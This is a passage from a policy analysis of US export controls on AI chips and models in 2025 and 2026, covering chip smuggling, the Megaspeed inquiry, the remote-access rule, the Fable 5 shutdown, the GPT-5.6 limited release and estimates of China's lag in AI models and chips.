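The figure of 1.5 gigawatts is less well supported, because much of it depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and outsiders cannot check. Grunewald describes an alleged smuggling case in which a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would mean nearly $40 billion of servers, more than three times what the trade figures show for 2026. Shipments from earlier years and by other routes could make up the difference. SemiAnalysis thinks the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. Some of the missing chips could also be in warehouses or data centres that the firm has not found.

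Grunewald works partly from individual cases like the one in Bangkok. Thailand's data centres total only a few hundred megawatts, so it is hard to see where in the country the company could have used so many servers. In most of these cases, a little-known firm ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need, and suppliers filled the order anyway. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Several of the people and companies involved deny wrongdoing, including the head of a Singaporean firm who has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

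The estimates are too rough to give a reliable total, but smuggling was clearly more than a marginal problem.

### Nvidia's influence and the Megaspeed inquiry

In 2018 and 2019 American officials quietly pressed the Dutch government to stop a sale by ASML. With AI chips, the American government also faced pressure from a company, Nvidia. Grunewald writes that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent years insisting there was no evidence of chip smuggling while lobbying to sell more to China.

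The US government changed policy in Nvidia's favor three times in 2025, when it ended the AI Diffusion Rule and reversed its restrictions on selling the H20 and the H200 to China. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped, but foreign governments had also opposed the Diffusion Rule, and the president, who was negotiating with China over trade, had his own reasons to offer it chips.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers such as Alibaba, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. That was more than three times as many as China had received under the H200 licences. BIS agents investigating the company suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and Nvidia later barred further sales to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes'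 *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026).

When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's stock in late 2025 at the government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that after visiting more warehouses it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

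*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times account of the case. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel emailed the Commerce Department agents investigating Megaspeed, writing that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official in the department, had given the company permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who reportedly told them to follow procedure strictly. Some officials thought the contact had broken procedure and might compromise the investigation. Commerce later suspended its investigation at the request of the Justice Department, which is now running a criminal inquiry.

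There is little evidence that the email stopped the investigation, although the order of events suggests it did. A criminal inquiry threatens a company more than an administrative one, so Megaspeed was hardly better off. Nobody had reported charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

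The delay in restricting Megaspeed itself is harder to excuse. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Commerce held up an Entity List designation for months, even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. Officials may have worried about disturbing the criminal case. On 23 November 2026, after the press had reported on the inquiry, Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations. *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that American companies now need a licence to sell technology to Megaspeed. The listing came eighteen months after the request for records, when Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, and it could do little about the chips the company already had.

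### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A week earlier, the government had restricted Megaspeed's main line of business with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

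An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company, wherever the data centre is. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. "Significant" means a total TPP above 12,000,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s

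ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway would have a total TPP of 72,000,000, six times the threshold. A developer with 758 H100s would need more than nine years to train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a training run between sites. A Chinese company could still rent several unconnected clusters below the threshold, which would be of little use for training one large model but could help run models for customers.

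The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already served such customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos to users of online shops and social media, and this exemption may be difficult to police. Alibaba and ByteDance run some of the world's largest such systems and also develop AI models. Many of the same chips can be used for both purposes, and an outsider could not easily tell which one a rented chip was being used for.

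Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, unless the buyer is an American company or is owned by one, and the seller reports the transaction. BIS considers chips sold to these countries more likely to be diverted than chips sold elsewhere. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which had never been enforced.

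Companies were more cautious than the rule required, as they had been with the 2007 rule on military uses. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks suspended loans for data centres.

The controls still left a large gap inside the United States. Chips that never left the country were not exports, so Chinese companies could legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

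### Strict controls or dependence on American chips

Both sides of the American debate want to keep China behind. They disagree about whether selling or renting it chips would help.

The argument for strict controls depends heavily on timing. AI already does some of the work of building better AI, and if it could soon do all of it, the country with the most computing power then might gain a lead that nobody could close. A restriction would be worth having even if China became self-sufficient in chips a few years later. Rhodium Group, which attributes this view to Anthropic and others, adds that if the technology is dangerous enough that American developers ought to slow down, the United States can safely do so only if China slows down too. Advocates can also point out that China was trying to build its own chip industry long before 2022, so selling it chips will not persuade it to stop. John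 Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, welcomed the November rule by declaring America's best AI chips "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced*, 2026).

Huang and others believe that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance. A Chinese company that uses Nvidia's chips does not give Huawei money or help it find faults in its products. The company's programmers also keep writing for Nvidia's software, which makes it expensive to switch later. Two earlier examples support this view. Chinese chipmakers had little use for domestic lithography machines while they could buy ASML's, and Chinese firms patented more after the 2007 rule. The argument is strongest for rented chips, because an American cloud company can see who its customers are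 and cut them off in a crisis, whereas Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold to China.

Selling American chips to China can create dependence only if China is willing to buy them. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20, and Chinese companies have taken few H200s. The scale of smuggling and renting suggests that the companies want American chips more than their government would like, but the government strongly influences what they buy.

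Rhodium Group estimated how different policies would affect the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms. In its first scenario, the United States lets Chinese firms rent chips through the large American cloud companies. In the second, the US government enforces the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | American advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
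|---|---|---|---|
| Rent through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The main objection to strict controls is that China's chip production would grow faster if China could not rent American chips. Even if the critics are entirely right, these figures imply that the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and that strict controls would give the United States a much larger advantage before then. The critics could still be right about the 2030s, when a stronger Chinese industry would keep growing. They also have a better case if AI advances gradually, because a few years of extra advantage would then matter less.

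All of this depends on Rhodium Group's forecasts of Chinese production, the hardest part to predict. It also assumes that the government can enforce whichever policy it chooses. A developer with access to smuggled chips has less reason to rent from an American company that can cut it off. Rhodium Group therefore considers closing the smuggling routes necessary for both policies, but it does not expect Washington to commit fully to either.

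### The bills before Congress

The H200 licences showed how easily a president can relax a control that exists only in BIS's rules. In 2026 members of Congress tried to write some of the restrictions into law by attaching them to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). It would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. A second measure, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track their chips to prevent smuggling. The Dutch government opposes a third, the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. China also objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global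 supply chains*, 2026). Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that chip restrictions should be left out of the bill to avoid harming the American industry.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last important obstacle in Congress on 3 December by agreeing to include all three (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A senior House Republican released the final text on 8 December. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that the text softens the MATCH Act but would still stop exports of several important tools that China can now buy (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

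The bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. BIS already refuses such sales by default, so the bill's main effect would be to stop the president from reversing the policy alone, as he did with the H200. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. On 8 December the bill was not yet law, but the House could vote as early as that week.

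## Controls on AI models and the people who build them, 2025 to 2026

Chip controls make it harder for a rival to build an AI model, but a rival that obtained a finished model would not need to build one. The United States tried twice in 2025 and 2026 to restrict finished models, first with a published rule that it never enforced and then with a letter to one company.

### Model weights and use over the internet

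A model's weights are the trained values of its parameters. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would take up one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Export law can treat sending such a file abroad like sending a blueprint.

Most users never receive the model's weights. They send a question to a data centre, where the model runs, and receive only the answer. BIS had long treated this kind of remote use, like the renting of chips, as outside export law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This held as long as foreign users could not download the software or otherwise receive code or controlled technology.

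Some developers, including several Chinese ones, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A government can ask such a developer not to publish the next model, but it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

### The weight control of January 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for its country tiers, also contained the first American control on the weights of advanced models. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers kept the weights private, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on

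10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 16.7 trillion tokens.

Training a model to the threshold would take 50,000 H100 chips about 58 days. The threshold measured the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer with a more efficient training method could have built a better model while staying below the threshold.

The rule also covered some weights produced abroad, through a new version of the foreign direct product rule. It included a warning to American cloud companies to be careful when training an advanced model for a foreign firm's US subsidiary and then handing over the weights.

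Nobody had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because in May 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). Six months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking Congress's auditors to decide the legal status of the press release announcing the rule's planned repeal, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS formally removed the control on model weights on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips (Morrison Foerster).

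The control was therefore in the regulations for 22 months without any test of whether it could work. *AI Export Controls*, a law-journal note (Cremean, 2025), argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why agencies had declined to impose substantial ones.

### The shutdown of Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help. The company consulted American security agencies and gave the model to 12 American companies, then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws. Foreign governments and businesses also wanted access. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that officials approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad.

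Anthropic then added about 50 more, according to a summary of a *Washington Post* report. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. But the episode damaged trust, and the NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before the next release.

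| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raises concerns about Fable 5 with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials reportedly give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5.21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an is-informed letter |
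| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline worldwide |
| 14 to 16 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington but reach no agreement |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Officials first tried privately to get the models withdrawn. One official said they spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Politico, as summarised by Digital Today, reported that they asked the company to take the models down within 24 hours. A person close to Anthropic said the government gave no warning of a security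 threat before setting the 90-minute deadline. Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times, and they had not objected.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence to supply the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). Under the deemed-export rule, the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too.

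The exemption of 26 June covered organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. It applied only to Mythos 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). When he withdrew the remaining controls four days later, he said he could bring them back if Anthropic broke its promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it would release future models (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

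According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The company also offered officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

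The order did little to keep technology from China. Anthropic already prohibited use of its products there, so most of the people who lost Fable 5 were in the United States and friendly countries. The order worked much better as a bargaining tool. In less than three weeks, the government obtained commitments covering future models, which an ordinary licence requirement for one product would not have given it.

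### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not say in his letter what the danger was. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest early explanation. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to defeat the safeguards, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had then acted reluctantly (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same weakness, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company.

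Kessler told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, because is-informed letters do not require that review (S&P Global (2026)).

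Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the weakness was narrow and that no company could make a model's safeguards perfect. Anthropic's later tests found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. If those findings were sound, the specific abilities in the report would have failed the foreign-availability test that BIS is supposed to apply to ordinary controls. Anthropic also said that the Center's researchers had found both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony, although very strong safeguards can still leave a risk that officials will not accept.

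The government had a better argument than Amazon's report alone. Mythos 5 was unusually good at attacking software, and Fable 5 was the same model behind filters, so an official who doubted those filters might reasonably have worried about what someone would find next. But this was equally true on 9 June, when the government allowed the release.

### Suspicions of a political motive

Some critics thought the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to allow the Pentagon every lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon called the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company. Anthropic was challenging that label in court when the June letter arrived.

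Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Officials disputed the comparison, saying that no other model had reached Mythos's level.

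Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and some evidence supports him. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's investors, and officials had approved wider foreign access to Mythos only weeks earlier. Within two weeks of the letter, officials also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the administration, to limit its next release. The security concern was therefore probably genuine, though the earlier dispute may still have made officials less patient with Anthropic than with another company.

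### Whether access to a model is an export

The letter cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second power an odd basis for an order that covered foreigners of every nationality.

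A larger difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not a release. A customer of Fable 5 sees answers but never the weights or the code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat those answers as a release of the model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill extending export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

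Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology broadly, as information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology in their own right. But the letter restricted the models themselves, regardless of what they were asked, and named no controlled items that the answers would help someone make.

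Free speech is also a problem, as it was for the encryption controls of the 1990s. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, called the letter's legal ground "very shaky". But Cremean argues that the government has one advantage in court, because judges usually defer to agencies on exports.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued over the loss of Fable 5. The controls ended a week later, so the government may avoid a ruling. The November rule on remote access did not settle the legal question, because it covers the use of chips in data centres, not the use of finished models.

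### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. The government reportedly decided on customers case by case, though its criteria were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*.

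OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request and expected to release the model widely within weeks. It released the model widely in July, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default (DW).

The company called the arrangement voluntary, and no law required it, but the company agreed two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not dare defy the White House. Kessler similarly told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

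This was a striking change from the executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. In the order, Trump asked developers to share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing, as the R Street Institute points out.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted a government right to approve customers for their most advanced systems. The public evidence is good for OpenAI's preview but limited for other companies, though an informal promise might leave no public record. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters. Meanwhile, BIS went from October 2025 to at least mid-July 2026 without adding anyone to the Entity List, the longest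 gap since 2008.

### Distillation and Chinese access

A rival can learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way.

Distillation gives the government its best argument for treating access as an export, because enough answers can transfer part of what the weights contain. The Harvard essay disputes this, comparing distillation with working out a program's source code from the version a computer runs. That is possible but laborious, and the deemed-export rule still does not cover the version a computer runs.

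Distillation is also hard to control by licence. A single question from a distiller can look just like one from an ordinary customer, and the loss comes from the total number of questions. Anthropic's ban on use from China is a partial defence, but someone in another country could collect answers and pass them on. Limiting a model to a few vetted customers should work better, but only while the limit lasts, which for GPT-5.6 was a few weeks.

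China could also restrict access to its own models. Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need to add very little to rules it published in 2023 to do so. Foreign users could keep running the published Chinese weights they already had, but might not get the next generation of models.

### Foreign researchers at American companies

Export law applies more naturally to a developer's staff than to its customers, because some employees work directly with the weights. If the government controlled only the weights, ordinary users would notice no change, but employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents could lose access. Rozenshtein warns that this might shut out some of the people needed to repair a model's safeguards and, in the long run, make it harder to recruit from abroad.

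Recruitment was already in trouble. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, including an 80 per cent fall in 2025 alone. If 100 people moved in 2017, about 11 moved in 2025 and

11 ÷ 0.2 = 55

moved the year before. About half of the total fall therefore happened in a single year. The June 2026 order came too late to have caused any of it, but it gave foreign researchers another reason for doubt. Britain once tried to stop its skilled workers from leaving. The American rules may have the opposite fault, since an expert who cannot use the best models at an American company can take a job, and years of experience, to a foreign one.

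### The reaction of allies

The shutdown alarmed governments that had done nothing to provoke it. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can shut it off. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it was shut down.

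Some European politicians called the order an American "kill switch". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, did not think it was aimed at Europe. It thought officials had most likely used export law because no other tool was immediately available, and that the restriction on foreigners came with it. This explanation of the motive is convincing, since Americans lost the models too, but it would do little to reassure a hospital that relied on one.

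Competitors used the shutdown to promote their own models. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model the day after the shutdown and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Training a large model takes longer than a day, so the order can only have affected when the developers released these models and how they advertised them. Rio built its model on one from Alibaba, so the model replaced dependence on an American company with dependence on a Chinese one.

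Woodward and Rogoyski argue for national AI capacity. They say that advanced models are becoming useful for defending computer networks, and that a country that can lose access to them within hours has a security problem. They compare this with the dependence on GPS that led even America's allies to build their own satellite navigation. They accept that the danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful cyberattacks still exploit basic failures such as unpatched software.

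They do not think that most countries can train their own leading models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such systems, and the cost of training at the frontier grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Over the three years that a country might need to build a programme, the cost would rise by a factor of

2³ = 8 to 3.5³ ≈ 43.

Running a finished model is much cheaper than training one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to keep published weights on computers they control, share larger facilities with their neighbours and negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that make the best models. Published weights are the most dependable of these, since a foreign government cannot switch off a copy that someone else already has. A guarantee from Washington would be less credible after June 2026, when the administration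 withdrew models from its allies' hospitals and companies without warning.

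## How far the AI controls have set China back by December 2026

In December 2026 the best models with published weights came from China, only a few months behind the best models that American companies offered to the public. China's own AI chips were about four years behind Nvidia's. That gap does not measure the computing power available to Chinese firms, which also includes foreign chips they have bought, rented or smuggled. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, but the G7 side dominant in chips and cloud computing.

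### How far Chinese models trail

To express a gap in months, an analyst takes a model's test score and finds the date when a rival first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Kimi scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that much was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, so the lag on 3 December was

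3 December − 1 September = 93 days.

By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The measured lag depends on the end date and the test used. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, which gives a lag of 64 days. But customers could already use the model over the internet on 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), which gives 52 days. Willison also noted that on another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored two points more than Fable 5.1 and was behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

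Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Open-weight models* that the lag in hacking skills is six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese models did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

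| Who made the estimate | When (2026) | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Hacking: GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

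Part of the difference may arise because developers can prepare for some tests more easily than others. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions or similar ones, so public tests probably understate the lag.

Unreleased models also distort the estimates, because an American company may finish a model months before selling it. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies in April 2026, two months before the public could use Fable 5. Anyone who dated that level of ability from the public release may have understated the American lead by up to two months. Government limits on releases can have the same effect. Officials asked OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 from most customers for a few weeks, which could have shrunk the measured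 gap without any improvement in Chinese models. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones, which would make the estimates overstate the American lead.

### How much computing power Chinese firms have

The strict controls in Rhodium Group's second scenario would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. If the American total is the same with and without them, the Chinese total must be smaller by

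1 − 6 ÷ 12 = 50 per cent.

Washington could therefore, in principle, cut off about half of the computing power that Chinese firms would otherwise have in 2027. This fits Grunewald's separate estimate that smuggled and rented chips already provide almost half.

By 2030 the result depends more on the output of Chinese factories. Under strict controls, that output makes the difference between a 17-fold and a 5-fold American advantage. These ratios understate the American advantage because they count only American computing power installed in the United States, leaving out American companies' data centres abroad.

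Chinese models trail American ones by months, a smaller gap than the difference in computing power would suggest. Epoch AI expects the computing power of Nvidia's yearly output to roughly double each year between 2026 and 2028. If a country's total computing power doubled every year, it would take about 2.6 years to grow sixfold, since 2^2.6 ≈ 6. By this rough measure, a country with a sixth of America's computing power would be more than two years behind.

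One likely reason is that American computing power is divided among several competing developers and many customers, whereas one Chinese company needs only enough for its own training runs. Chinese developers can also read published research and train their models on the answers of American ones.

### How many advanced chips China makes

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's sales rise from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so Epoch AI converts both totals into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power:

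Huawei: 880,000

Nvidia: 23,000,000

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent

Even at the upper end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei's share would be only about 6 per cent.

Memory limits Huawei's AI chip output in 2026 more than anything else. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that the United States restricted in December 2024. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before those controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026.

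| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

On these figures, only 16 per cent of the chips have Chinese HBM. That may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

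The 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, though its memory is about as fast. Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the 950DT. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does only about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips have the same memory speed per dollar. Nvidia's software is also better, so its real advantage is probably larger.

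The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached a similar estimate of Huawei's share, though it assumed higher production. If Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. CFR argues for keeping the controls, but its production assumptions favour Huawei.

Less is known about other Chinese chips. 3DTested's *Chinese tech firm Cambricon looks to step into Nvidia void* relays a Bloomberg report that Cambricon, a smaller designer, planned to triple its production in 2026, although it was unclear who would make the chips. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also expanding, but they need the same scarce memory as Huawei, so their growth adds less to China's total than their separate plans suggest.

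Factory capacity may also be a limit, although SemiAnalysis predicted in 2025 that SMIC would soon be able to make enough of the processors themselves. It expected SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026. Tom's Hardware, however, expected Huawei's planned 750,000 950PR chips to fall short of demand, and reported that the chip's price had risen by about 20 per cent.

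*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei announced at a conference in September 2026 that its next training chip would arrive nine months early, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said there that the company could barely meet demand within China, according to the Taiwanese news report *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (SETN). Huawei also cut the number of chips in its next large computing system from 15,488 to 4,096. Experts quoted in the SETN report attributed the cut to limited production capacity and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

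### Evidence that the controls caused delay

Chinese developers' experience is the most direct evidence. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. A company with free access to Nvidia's chips would have avoided this delay, although Epoch AI does not say how long it was. DeepSeek has since had more success running finished models on Huawei's chips, which is easier than training them.

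Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Any company might underestimate demand, so the pause alone is weak evidence that the controls held Moonshot back. But an American company could have legally bought or rented more Nvidia chips, while Moonshot had fewer options. Test scores do not reveal this kind of shortage, because they measure how good a model is, not how many people can use it.

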